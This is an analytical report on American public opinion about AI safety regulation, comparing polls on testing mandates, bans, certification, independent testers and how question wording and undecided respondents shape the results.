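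YouGov polled 1,136 registered voters nationwide about SB 1047 from September 11 to 13, 2024, for Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports that 80% wanted Newsom to sign it, but does not give the question or the shares who disagreed or were unsure. In AIPI's July poll, 52% of Californians wanted him to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% were not sure. Among those with an opinion, 79% wanted him to sign, so the higher national figure could reflect fewer undecided answers rather than greater enthusiasm outside California.

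A later poll found similarly high support in Massachusetts, another Democratic-leaning state. The MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* reports that 75% of 1,264 registered voters supported a package of AI safety rules, 13% opposed it, and 66% wanted Massachusetts to act before the federal government did. The firm drew its sample from the voter file and polled from June 23 to July 1, 2026, with a margin of error of 3.7 points after accounting for weighting. Anthropic paid for the survey. The package was broader than a testing mandate. The bill would require major developers to create safety frameworks and would set up a commission to consider matters such as outside audits (GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026)).

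## Polls that made people choose between testing, a ban and no rules

People who support an AI safety rule when a pollster describes it might still prefer a ban or a lighter rule if offered one. In five national polls between June 2024 and December 2025 that made respondents choose, more picked government rules than picked either a ban or letting developers do as they choose. The lead ranged between about two to one and twelve to one, and depended heavily on the alternative offered.

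### Three options, two at a time

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,228 people through online panels from January 19 to 21, 2025, for Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. The margin of error was 3.5 points. Respondents compared three approaches to regulation, choosing between two at a time.

The ban would temporarily make it illegal to build AI systems larger than existing ones. Developers could build more powerful systems only after further research had proved them safe. Under "no regulation", developers would face no new rules, and users would be responsible if they used a model for something illegal.

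Under "safety mandates", developers would have to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models. They could release a model only after a government oversight board certified that they had properly accounted for extreme risks, such as its use to create biological weapons or launch cyberattacks. The description does not mention tests, though a board would presumably need test results to decide.

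| Options | Result | Not sure | Winner's share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mandates or no regulation | Mandates 73%, no regulation 7% | 20% | 91% |
| Safety mandates or a ban | Mandates 58%, ban 20% | 22% | 74% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban 48%, no regulation 18% | 34% | 73% |

The last column leaves out people who were not sure.

Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* concludes from the bottom row that the public would rather halt AI development entirely than let it go ahead unchecked. The question doesn't support such a strong claim, because the ban applied only to systems larger than existing ones and would end once research showed that larger systems were safe.

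The poll also described the options unevenly. It named two frightening dangers that safety mandates would prevent, but no benefit of having no regulation, such as faster medical research or cheaper products. If it had named one, more than 7% might have chosen no regulation.

### Why the alternative changes the result

Safety mandates are stricter than no regulation but less strict than a ban. People who want a ban usually prefer mandates to no regulation, because mandates at least restrict developers, and people who want no regulation usually prefer mandates to a ban. Mandates therefore gain some second-choice supporters when a poll leaves out either alternative. They gain more when it leaves out the ban, because more people want a ban than want no regulation.

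Had AIPI offered all three options at once, it would probably have found about 52% for mandates, 20% for a ban and 7% for no regulation, with about a fifth of respondents not sure. Mandates would still have won clearly, but with much less than the 73% they got against no regulation alone. This estimate assumes that the 20% who chose a ban over mandates all chose mandates over no regulation, and that the 7% who chose no regulation over mandates all chose mandates over a ban. Subtracting the 20% from the 73% leaves 53% who liked mandates best, and subtracting the 7% from the 58% who chose mandates over a ban leaves 51%.

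An earlier AIPI question presented several approaches together, but it can't be used to check this estimate. AIPI's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports that in June 2024, 80% of voters preferred mandates with certification and 24% preferred self-regulation. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have backed both.

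When respondents were asked to choose between a ban and no regulation, support for the ban was about 28 points higher than its estimated share of first choices. Support for no regulation was 11 points higher, and "not sure" was about 13 points higher. Supporters of mandates seem to have leaned toward the ban as their second choice, though about a quarter of them would not pick either option. These are net changes, so individuals may have moved in other directions too.

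AIPI later showed the effect of the alternative more directly by keeping the wording of the ban option the same. In June 2026, 57% chose to ban local data centers when the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was to allow them with guardrails (AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026)).

Restrictions on AI development can also look much more popular when a poll offers no alternatives. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of 1,509 adults favored such a pause, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. The polling firm sponsored the survey itself and conducted it from July 30 to August 4, 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. In AIPI's poll, only 20% chose a temporary ban when mandates were also an option. "Pause" sounds milder than "ban", but that alone probably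 can't explain the 47-point gap. Most people who would accept a pause apparently prefer something less drastic when it is available.

### Other choices, with and without a cost

The most lopsided result came from an online survey of 2,257 likely voters that Tavern Research conducted for Demand Progress on November 24 and 25, 2025. Respondents could say that developers of advanced AI should have to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models, or that developers should decide for themselves whether their models were safe enough. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), 86% chose required standards, 7% chose leaving it to developers, and 8% were not sure, with a margin of error of 2.4 points.

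The question did not mention cost or testing, though a developer could hardly show that it met a safety standard without some kind of test. In the published order, it came just after questions about whether respondents trusted AI companies to prioritize safety (70% did not) and whether large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy (78% thought they did). After giving those answers, few people were likely to let the companies judge their own models.

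In a late June 2024 poll with a margin of error of 3.4 points, AIPI asked 1,040 Americans to choose between testing and a more attractive alternative, a decisive advantage over China. TIME reported that 50% thought the United States should use its lead in AI to keep every country from developing powerful AI, through "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements". Another 23% thought it should build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain the advantage over China. The remaining 27% chose neither.

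The 50% is a poor measure of support for testing, because the answer tied testing to the much larger goal of stopping powerful AI everywhere. People who wanted American companies to test their models and then release them had no suitable answer to choose. Another question in the poll offered a more modest form of caution, preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred this to moving as fast as possible.

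The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, released a poll in December 2025 in which Americans preferred regulating AI to banning further research by 62% to 18%, according to the HuffPost article *The Coming War Over AI Will Define The 2026 Midterms* (2025). The other 20% chose neither. Among those who chose one, about 78% chose regulation, close to the 74% who chose mandates over a ban in AIPI's January poll.

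The two polls differ on whether people prefer a ban to no regulation. In Searchlight's poll, 30% favored a ban and 34% favored continued, unregulated development, whereas AIPI found 48% to 18% in favor of its ban. This is probably because the two bans were different. AIPI offered a temporary limit on larger systems, while HuffPost describes Searchlight's option as a ban on the technology or on further research, which could rule out even research into making AI safe. Transformer's conclusion that the public prefers a ban to no regulation therefore depends on the ban being mild. In both polls, people preferred regulation to a ban.

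The table lists these results alongside the September 2025 Demand Progress question on oversight and speed. An asterisk again marks a remainder.

| Date | Sponsor and pollster | Sample | More restrictive option | Less restrictive option | More restrictive | Less restrictive | Not sure | More restrictive, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late June 2024 | AI Policy Institute | 1,040 Americans | Safety restrictions and testing, to prevent powerful AI anywhere | Build as fast as possible to beat China | 50% | 23% | 27%* | 68% |
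| September 6–11, 2025 | Demand Progress, Bullfinch Group | 2,000 adults | More oversight, slower progress | Faster progress, less oversight | 54% | 23% | 23% | 70% |
| November 24–25, 2025 | Demand Progress, Tavern Research | 2,257 likely voters | Required standards before release | Developers decide | 86% | 7% | 8% | 92% |
| December 2025 (release) | Searchlight Institute | Americans, number not given | Ban further research | Regulate AI | 18% | 62% | 20%* | 23% |
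| December 2025 (release) | Searchlight Institute | Americans, number not given | Ban | Continued, unregulated development | 30% | 34% | 36%* | 47% |

More than 90% of respondents who picked a side preferred rules when the alternative was to leave developers alone and the pollster mentioned no benefit from doing so, both in this table and in AIPI's January poll. The share was about 70% when the alternative was said to bring faster progress or an advantage over China, so respondents evidently noticed what they would be giving up. In Searchlight's poll, roughly two-thirds similarly wanted the government to regulate AI for safety and privacy even if this slowed American development relative to China's.

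### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 survey had respondents rate regulation and a pause separately, from strong support to strong opposition. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many supported regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. It also reports that 12% opposed strong regulation and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. Because people could support both heavy regulation and a pause, we can't tell from the nine-point gap which they would choose.

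Another question did ask for a single view. It concerned "expert-level" AI, meaning systems that work on their own and match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks. In reply, 17% said that companies should never develop it, 40% that development should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, and 5% that it should go ahead as quickly as possible. For "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed the best human performance at nearly all mental tasks, 30% said never and 34% said only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (That article discloses that the Future of Life Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

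None of these answers described a law requiring tests of the models companies sell now. A person could want both such a law for today's chatbots and a ban on superhuman AI without contradiction.

### Whether weak views explain the result

Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, told TIME in 2024 that people see halting AI as unrealistic and leaving industry unregulated as risky, and that they overwhelmingly want a third option with guardrails when pollsters offer one. But offering that option may itself create the preference. People who have hardly thought about AI may avoid whatever sounds extreme and so choose a policy between a ban and no rules, regardless of what it contains.

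Mandates can still look like a compromise when a poll shows only two options at a time. In AIPI's January poll, both alternatives to mandates sounded extreme, so a cautious person could have picked mandates each time. If respondents saw the questions in the published order, they chose between a ban and no regulation before reading about mandates, which would have made mandates look even more like a compromise.

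Respondents could say they were not sure, and at least a fifth did so in each question. That share was 12 to 14 points higher when mandates were not an option. If all of these extra people had no real preference and had picked mandates only because they sounded moderate, counting them as unsure would cut support for mandates from 58% to 46%, against 20% for the ban, and from 73% to 59%, against 7% for no regulation. The number of people with weak views could be higher, since some may have picked a side in all three questions. But support for the ban would equal support for mandates only if about two-thirds of the people who chose mandates over the ban had no real preference.

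In the November Demand Progress poll, 86% chose required standards even though the poll did not offer a ban, which could have made the standards look moderate by comparison. Respondents were evenly split on regulation of business in general, with 45% worried more that the government would regulate too much and 44% that it would not regulate enough. On AI, 68% worried about too little regulation and 21% about too much.

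A better test offers a moderate alternative instead of an extreme one. In a June 2026 AIPI survey, 65% preferred required government review of advanced models and 22% preferred voluntary review. When the alternative was no regulation, 78% in the same survey preferred mandates and 8% preferred no regulation. An extreme alternative may therefore add some points to support for mandates, but a majority still preferred a legal requirement when the alternative was voluntary review.

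The Future of Life Institute's results give more support to the view that a policy's place in the list may well affect how many people choose it. Waiting until AI is proven safe was the strictest option in AIPI's January poll, where it drew 20% against mandates. In the institute's survey, which also offered the stricter option "never", waiting drew 40% for expert-level AI and 34% for superhuman AI. The surveys described different technologies, and the institute's question included no testing mandate, so the effect of position can't be isolated. Still, the possibility is a reason to trust the exact percentages less than the policies' order of popularity.

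### Certification or any safety rule

AIPI's January 2025 question combined safety measures, security standards and certification by a government board, so a respondent who liked only the safety measures would still have chosen mandates over no regulation. A later change of wording suggests that many did. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a June 2026 version that replaced the board with required "guardrails" against extreme risks. Among people who chose an option, 91% preferred mandates to no regulation, the same as in January 2025, and 76% preferred them to a ban, compared with 74% earlier. The comparison is imperfect because the surveys were 17 months apart and the later one covered only likely voters. Still, removing the board should have changed the results more if it had been an important reason to choose or reject mandates.

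The January results are therefore good evidence that most people with a view prefer binding safety rules to no rules or a ban, but weak evidence that they want a public body to approve each model. To find that out, a pollster would have to ask people to choose between required testing with certification and required testing without it. None of the five polls offered this choice, which is roughly the one between the American AI Security Act and Anthropic's draft bill.

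## What people say after reading the arguments for and against

Respondents in most of these polls read a few sentences about a policy before judging it. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, used a survey of about 20 minutes that included a briefing and arguments from both sides. At the end, 79% wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a test before use. The question covered software that decides on matters such as loans and medical coverage, so the result is only indirect evidence of support for testing advanced models.

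### How the surveys work

Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call their method a policymaking simulation because it imitates how a legislator reaches a decision. Respondents read a briefing on the policies under discussion, rate strongly worded arguments for and against them, and only then make a recommendation. Experts on each side of the debate review the whole text to check that the briefing is accurate and balanced and that the arguments are the strongest their side makes. The researchers revise the text in response and use a readability formula to check that someone with a high school education could follow it.

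Pollsters have run surveys of this kind in the United States since the 1990s, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects. Most sponsors of the polls above advocate policies, but the Program for Public Consultation states in *Common Ground 2026* (2026) that it does not. It does hope to find agreement, though, and argues in *What is Public Consultation?* that its method is likely to be "a force for greater consensus".

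The 2025 survey ran online from July 30 to August 7, in English and Spanish, with 1,202 adults from several opt-in panels. The Program calculated its margin of error as

margin of error = √( (1 + variance of the weights) / n )

where *n* is the number of respondents. If everyone counted equally, this would give 2.9 points, almost the same as the usual formula at 50% support. The weights raised it to 3.0 points. The increase is small because the Program balanced the sample before weighting it, but the respondents were still volunteers, and the response rate was 7.9%. People willing to spend 20 minutes on a policy survey may differ from those who aren't.

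The method depends on people reading the material, so the Program removed anyone who completed the first quarter of the survey at roughly three times the average reading speed. It also used an honesty question to catch people who claimed, for example, to have won an Olympic gold medal in the past week.

### The proposal

Respondents first read about the benefits of AI, such as detecting tumors earlier, and about problems such as errors, bias and the theft of private data. They then read that the government can regulate in two ways. It can act only after a product has harmed consumers, or it can try to prevent the harm, as it does by requiring tests of new drugs.

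The proposal took the second approach. It covered any new AI program that would make decisions that significantly affect people's healthcare, banking, housing, education, employment, legal services or utilities. Examples included programs that decide who gets a loan, a job or government benefits, or whether an insurer pays for a medical treatment.

The government or an independent third party it had verified would run the tests. The tests would check whether a program followed regulations and professional best practices, protected private data, resisted hacking and avoided unintended bias against groups of people. A program that failed "would not be approved for general use".

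This is close to government certification, so respondents were judging a stricter rule than a testing requirement alone. It also appears stricter than Senator Ron Wyden's Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025, the American bill that the Program cites as similar. In its notes, the Program describes the bill as requiring impact assessments and the correction of any problems found, and doesn't mention approval. The proposal was also modeled on the European Union's AI Act.

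### Five pairs of arguments

Respondents rated ten arguments, one at a time, as very convincing, somewhat convincing, somewhat unconvincing or very unconvincing. The table gives the share who found each one very or somewhat convincing, with the "very convincing" share in brackets. No more than 1% of respondents left any given argument unrated.

| Argument in favor | Convincing | Argument against | Convincing |
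|---|---|---|---|
| The government should prevent harm to millions of people, as it does with drugs and chemicals | 83% (39%) | The government should wait for clear evidence of a problem, because caution raises costs and slows innovation | 60% (20%) |
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors, so caution is worth some lost innovation | 84% (40%) | Industry already tests voluntarily and can move faster than the government | 64% (22%) |
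| AI programs have caused irreversible harm, as when one wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud | 84% (47%) | Some hiccups are normal, and existing law already makes companies liable for harm | 62% (20%) |
| Companies have used AI to harm customers for profit, as when health insurers wrongly denied claims | 82% (45%) | Companies that harm customers lose them, so the market will solve the problem | 59% (19%) |
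| Many programs treat racial minorities, older people and women worse | 77% (33%) | Federal bureaucrats could build their own political bias into the tests | 69% (25%) |

Majorities found every argument convincing, but even the weakest argument in favor convinced more people than the strongest one against. The most convincing objection, about bureaucrats, is mainly about who controls the tests, so someone could agree with it and still want an independent laboratory to test AI programs. The least convincing objection, that the market will fix the problem, would rule out mandatory testing altogether.

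Even after expert review, the supporters' case had the advantage of concrete examples. Three of its arguments described real programs that had hurt people, and the two about unemployment fraud and health insurance had the highest "very convincing" ratings. No opposing argument described anyone the tests would hurt, such as a patient waiting for a delayed diagnostic program. But the argument about bias, which described a lending program that rejected more applicants from disadvantaged groups than human loan officers would, was the least convincing of the five in favor.

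### How the same person can accept both sides

Many respondents must have found both arguments in a pair convincing. In the last pair, 77% found the argument in favor convincing and 69% the argument against. Those shares add up to 146%, so at least 46% of respondents found both convincing. Calculated the same way, the minimum for every pair is between 41% and 48%.

Most people who found an objection convincing still favored the proposal in their final recommendation. The objection about bureaucrats was convincing to 69% of respondents, and 79% favored the proposal, so at least 48% did both, or about 70% of those who found the objection convincing. For each of the other four objections, that share was at least 64%.

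Respondents could find both arguments in a pair convincing without contradicting themselves, since they did not have to choose between them and "somewhat convincing" may only mean that an argument has a point. On average, 41% found an argument in favor very convincing, compared with 21% for an argument against.

Most of the objections also concern the drawbacks of testing, and a person can accept these and still support it. One argument in favor included the concession that caution might slow some innovation, and 84% found the argument convincing. Likewise, someone may believe that officials could misuse the tests but worry more about an insurer misusing an untested program. In *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Program for Public Consultation quotes its director, Steven Kull, as saying that the public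 is wary of government regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI.

Some respondents may call any reasonable-sounding paragraph convincing. That would raise the ratings of both sides, so the gap between them is more reliable than the absolute figures. On average, 82% found the arguments in favor convincing, while only 63% found the arguments against convincing. A tendency to agree can't explain that gap unless respondents also tired of the objections, which came second in every pair in the published questionnaire.

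### The final recommendation

After respondents read the arguments, the Program asked them to rate the proposal from 0 ("not at all acceptable") to 10 ("very acceptable"), with 5 meaning "just tolerable". Seventy percent rated it above 5, 15% chose 5 and 15% rated it below 5. When the Program then asked them to decide, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it.

Some of that support was lukewarm. Only 70% of respondents rated the proposal above the midpoint, so at least 9% favored it while rating it just tolerable or worse.

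The 79% also looks higher than it should next to the polls described earlier, because those polls had more undecided respondents. Among people who took a side, support was about 80% in the Program's survey, compared with 86% for proof of safety in Demand Progress' poll a month later. The objections may have persuaded a few people, or undecided respondents may have leaned against the proposal when they had to choose. The proposals also differed, because only the Program's described who would run the tests and what would happen to an AI program that failed.

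### Whether the reading changed the answer

The Program for Public Consultation asked for a recommendation only once, at the end, so its 2025 results can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Its later *National Common Ground Surveys* (2026) offers a rough comparison, because the Program asked adults about similar proposals without the briefing or the arguments. It explained in one sentence that the aim was to ensure that decision-making programs followed regulations, protected data and avoided bias, then gave the proposal in one line: "For new AI programs, require they first pass a government-designed test."

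| Field dates | Sample | Proposal in substance | Arguments read | Favor | Oppose | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 30–August 7, 2025 | 1,202 adults | New decision-making programs must pass tests before use | Five on each side | 79% | 20% | 0% |
| February 11–26, 2026 | About 2,000 adults | The same, in one line | None | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| July 30–August 7, 2025 | 1,202 adults | Government may audit decision-making programs already in use | Those on testing | 78% | 23% | 0% |
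| February 11–26, 2026 | About 2,000 adults | The same, in one line | None | 74% | 25% | 1% |

Support for testing was practically the same whether or not people had read the arguments. The 2026 survey had a margin of error of 2.9 points, so a difference of about four points between the two surveys could be due to chance. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

High support for testing doesn't seem to depend on people being unaware of the objections. In California, 28% of voters supported SB 1047 when Bold Decision gave them only reasons to oppose it. The Program's respondents read five objections, but each followed an argument in favor, and support stayed near 80%. Objections probably reduce support most when people read them without arguments in favor.

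The surveys took place six months apart, and the shorter question did not mention independent testers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reading the arguments. The reading could also have moved many people in each direction without changing the total. A better test would give the arguments to a random half of the sample and compare the two halves. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* used control groups when 202 people from across the country discussed Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms in October 2025.

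Outside the national sample, the Program for Public Consultation put the one-line question to 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts from May 27 to June 25, 2026. Support ranged from 71% to 85%, though some of that spread is chance, since the margins of error were as wide as 7.6 points. The Program had chosen its 2026 questions because earlier surveys had found majorities for them in both parties, so they aren't a fair sample of everything Congress might do about AI.

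### Audits and access to training data

The audits in the 2025 survey would check the same things as the tests, but on programs already in use. A company whose program had problems would have to fix them and distribute a corrected version. Respondents read no separate arguments about audits. Their ratings of audits matched those for testing, with 70% above the midpoint, 15% at it and 15% below.

Support was nearly the same for audits (78%) and tests (79%), even though a failed test can keep a program off the market and an audit of this kind cannot. People may want both, or they may have been judging the general idea of government checks, as respondents to the AI Policy Institute's 2023 questions seem to have done.

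Support was slightly lower for requiring companies to tell the government, on request, how they trained an AI program and where they got the data. The Program for Public Consultation found 74% in favor and 26% opposed. Before answering, respondents read arguments for and against the rule. 59% found it convincing that disclosure could expose trade secrets, and 66% found it convincing that the government should have to persuade a judge before searching a company's property. Larger shares, 78% and 80%, found the two arguments in favor convincing.

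### From loan software to advanced models

A law like the one in the survey would cover a small program that scores loan applications, but it would cover an advanced model only if someone intended to use it for such decisions. The tests would also miss the dangers that lead people to propose mandatory testing of advanced models. For instance, they would check whether outsiders could hack the program, but not whether the program could help someone hack a power grid or develop biological weapons.

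Some of the 79% may have wanted protection from automated decisions more than they wanted AI safety testing in general. The harms in the survey are familiar, and many people already dislike the use of AI in such decisions. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Program for Public Consultation, cites an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll in which 67% were uncomfortable with AI screening loan applications and 71% with AI screening health insurance claims. Still, someone who wants tests for loan software might well want them for a model that could help build a weapon.

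The danger from advanced models is more disputed. The briefing that respondents read described fears that AI could become uncontrollable or help attackers take down energy grids, but it called such concerns "long term or hypothetical" and added that some experts considered them exaggerated. None of the survey's five objections mentioned losing ground to China or burdening developers of open-source AI, which both come up in debates about advanced models.

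The comparison with new drugs might also have raised support. The briefing presented it as a neutral explanation, and the first argument in favor then repeated it. The briefing gave no familiar example of a product that the government regulates only after something goes wrong. Respondents did also read the objection that AI programs are "nothing like new drugs". But the one-line question in 2026 drew 78% support without the comparison, so the comparison probably explains little of the result.

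The Program's closest question to the subject of advanced models, asked in February 2024, was about an international agency for large-scale AI. The agency would inspect large AI projects to check that people could always shut the programs down, that security was robust and that the programs did not cause major unintended problems. Respondents read one argument for the agency and one against, and a majority found each convincing. Kull and colleagues found that 77% of 3,610 registered voters wanted the United States to work toward such an agency. The Program did not repeat the question in 2025, when its only international proposal was a treaty against weapons that choose to fire without a human decision (74% in favor, 26% opposed).

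The short national survey of February 2026 also found that 77% favored working toward a treaty to regulate large-scale AI, while 22% were opposed and 1% did not answer. These results show that support for oversight extends beyond loan and hiring software. But neither question described a required test before release, and a person could favor international inspections because a national law would bind only American companies.

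## What random-sample polls from Gallup, Pew and others show

Most of the polls described so far used opt-in panels. In polls of randomly selected Americans, majorities also wanted the government to do more to regulate AI or worried that it would do too little. The most relevant result is from a 2025 Gallup survey, in which 72% said independent experts should test AI systems before release. Gallup did not ask whether the law should require those tests, and neither did the other pollsters cited below.

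### Safety rules at the cost of speed

Gallup ran the survey online from April 25 to May 5, 2025, with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit. The sample was 3,128 adults, according to Uchida (2025), in *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI*. (The two organizations ran Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) with a new sample in June 2026.)

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development. Another 9% wanted the government to prioritize developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Majorities in every party favored maintaining the rules.

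Vigers and Lall refer readers to the Gallup Panel, which people cannot join by signing up. Gallup recruits members by dialing random phone numbers and drawing random addresses (Gallup, 2025). The article on the 2025 results gives no margin of error, but Gallup reported a margin of 2.6 points for a late 2024 survey of 3,975 panel members, about 1.7 times the margin for a simple random sample of that size. The same ratio would give about 2.9 points for 3,128 people, far less than the 71-point lead.

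The 80% does not measure support for mandatory testing. Vigers and Lall note that the poll did not cover which rules people wanted to keep. In spring 2025 there was no federal testing mandate to maintain, and Biden's reporting requirement was no longer in force. Some respondents may have been thinking of privacy, since the question combined AI safety with data security. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that most adults in an August 2024 Pew survey were highly worried about the misuse of data.

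Other answers in the Gallup survey also suggest caution about the 80% figure. Asked who should create the rules, 54% chose the US government, 53% chose companies working together and 16% chose each company for itself. People could evidently choose more than one answer, since these shares total more than 100%. If everyone answered both questions, at least 26% of adults wanted the government to maintain safety rules but did not choose it to write rules for AI companies. Some of the 80% may just have been reluctant to give up rules they assumed already existed, though not choosing the government need not mean opposing government rules.

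That reluctance could help explain why Gallup found more support than the Bullfinch Group did four months later, when Bullfinch asked an opt-in sample to choose between oversight and speed. Among people who chose a side, about 90% in Gallup's survey and 70% in Bullfinch's preferred the cautious answer. Gallup asked about keeping rules, while Bullfinch asked about adding oversight, and only Gallup mentioned data security.

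In Gallup's poll, 79% of respondents also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% held that view and still put rules ahead of speed. They may not have seen a conflict. Gallup's trade-off mentioned slower development but not being overtaken by another country, and respondents could have believed that American companies would stay ahead while following the rules. The Searchlight Institute's December 2025 poll did mention falling behind China, and about two-thirds still wanted regulation.

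### Who should run the tests

Gallup also asked who should conduct safety tests and evaluations of AI systems before release. Independent experts were the most popular choice at 72%, followed by the government at 48% and each company at 37%. The shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one answer.

The question was about who should test AI systems and did not cover whether testing should be mandatory. A person who named independent experts might want Congress to require outside tests, or might be satisfied with the voluntary pledges of July 2023, under which independent experts were to do part of the testing. As Vigers and Lall describe it, the question also did not cover what should happen to a system that fails.

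The answers are more informative about self-testing. Since 72% named independent experts, at most 28% named only the company. At least 35% named independent experts but not the company. Many Americans evidently don't think a developer's own tests are enough, although some who left out the company might accept its tests as a first step.

In October 2023, Deltapoll found that people in Britain preferred outside experts to a government-backed institute. The published summary from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation left it unclear whether Americans had the same preference, but Gallup's results suggest they do. The gap was 24 points in the United States and 14 in Britain, though the sizes aren't comparable because Gallup's respondents chose from a list.

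The 52% who didn't choose the government may still have wanted it involved in AI safety. In Gallup's late 2024 survey, 96% said the government should deal with national security threats from AI, including 62% who thought it should take the lead over businesses. People may want the government to be responsible for these dangers but trust specialists more to examine the software. A law could do both by requiring tests and having outside experts run them. Anthropic's draft bill comes fairly close to this, whereas the American AI Security Act gives the evaluation to the National Security Agency, which might appeal to fewer people.

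Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted to maintain safety rules and 72% wanted independent experts to test AI, so at least 52% wanted both. The overlap would be about 58% if the two opinions were unrelated, and higher if people who favored rules were more likely to favor independent tests. Somewhat more than half of adults therefore probably wanted outside tests before release and would accept slower development for the sake of safety rules. No other random-sample result here comes closer to showing support for a mandate, but this one still falls short because those people may have had rules other than testing in mind.

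### Too much regulation or too little

Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether they worry more that the government will go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. It surveys members of its American Trends Panel, whom it recruits by drawing home addresses at random. To reach members without home internet, Pew gave them tablets and data plans until June 2024, and its more recent surveys include some phone interviews. Pew Research Center (2025) reports a margin of error of 1.6 points for a survey of 5,023 adults.

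For the first of these polls, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 131 Internet Topline* (2023) reports that 67% of respondents who had heard of ChatGPT worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating the use of chatbots, 31% worried more that it would go too far, and 2% did not answer. Pew surveyed 5,057 people from July 17 to 23, 2023, and put this question only to the 3,813 who had heard of ChatGPT.

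In the same week, YouGov's poll for the AI Policy Institute found that 65% supported requiring proof of safety before release and 11% opposed it. Nearly the same share took the cautious side in Pew's poll, but almost three times as many took the other side. Pew's published results list no "not sure" answer, so people with no firm view had to choose a side or skip the question. Pew also raised the possibility that government might go too far, while the AI Policy Institute's proposal was about making products safe.

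Pew surveyed 5,410 adults about AI in general from August 12 to 18, 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that about six in ten worried more about too little regulation than about too much. Another 16% were uncertain, so at most about a quarter worried more about too much. Excluding the uncertain, about seven in ten worried more about too little, much as in 2023.

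These questions do not measure support for testing. Someone who fears weak regulation may care mainly about deepfakes or jobs and have no opinion on testing. Someone who fears the government will go too far may still accept a short list of required safety tests, and might even prefer that to a new agency with broad powers. The answers also depend on what people expect the government to do. Someone who wants strict rules but assumes Congress will pass them has little reason to worry about too little regulation.

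In the August 2024 survey, 62% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly, so at least 21% lacked confidence in both. This may be one reason Gallup's respondents preferred independent experts to either the government or the companies as testers, though the two surveys interviewed different people eight months apart.

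Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 69% of respondents thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, 15% disagreed, and 16% gave no opinion. Interviewers dialed random landline and cell phone numbers from April 3 to 7, 2025, and reached 1,562 adults. The margin of error was 2.5 points, which matches the formula for a simple random sample, so it probably does not account for weighting.

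Quinnipiac asked about the use of AI, and a person could want rules on how employers or police use an AI program without wanting rules on what its developer must do before release. Respondents in the same poll were uneasy about particular uses, such as screening job applications (64% uncomfortable).

### A federal agency, and oversight in general

In a January 2023 phone poll, Monmouth University asked about an FDA-like agency for AI. This idea is closer to government certification than what Gallup asked about, though the question did not describe any test. Fifty-five percent supported the agency, 41% opposed it, and only 4% took no side.

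Monmouth's poll found much more opposition than the opt-in polls by Public First and Rethink Priorities that spring. Differences in the number of undecided people explain only part of the gap, since support among those who took a side was 57% in Monmouth's poll, compared with 68% and 77% in the other two.

Monmouth's random sample may have included more people who distrust both surveys and government. Polling by phone may also have mattered, because people who would tick "don't know" on a screen often give an interviewer an answer. If most of those people leaned against a new agency, opposition would rise more than support. Monmouth also polled first, when fewer people had used a chatbot. The three polls don't show which of these explanations are right, but Monmouth's result is a good reason to doubt that three-quarters of Americans would support an FDA for AI.

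RAND's American Life Panel produced a much more favorable result on a vaguer question. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 how important it was to monitor the most capable AI systems for safety and have a responsible entity oversee them. On a scale up to 10, 78% rated this 6 or higher, including 48% who rated it 10. The paper calls the sample nationally representative and refers readers elsewhere for how the panel recruits its members.

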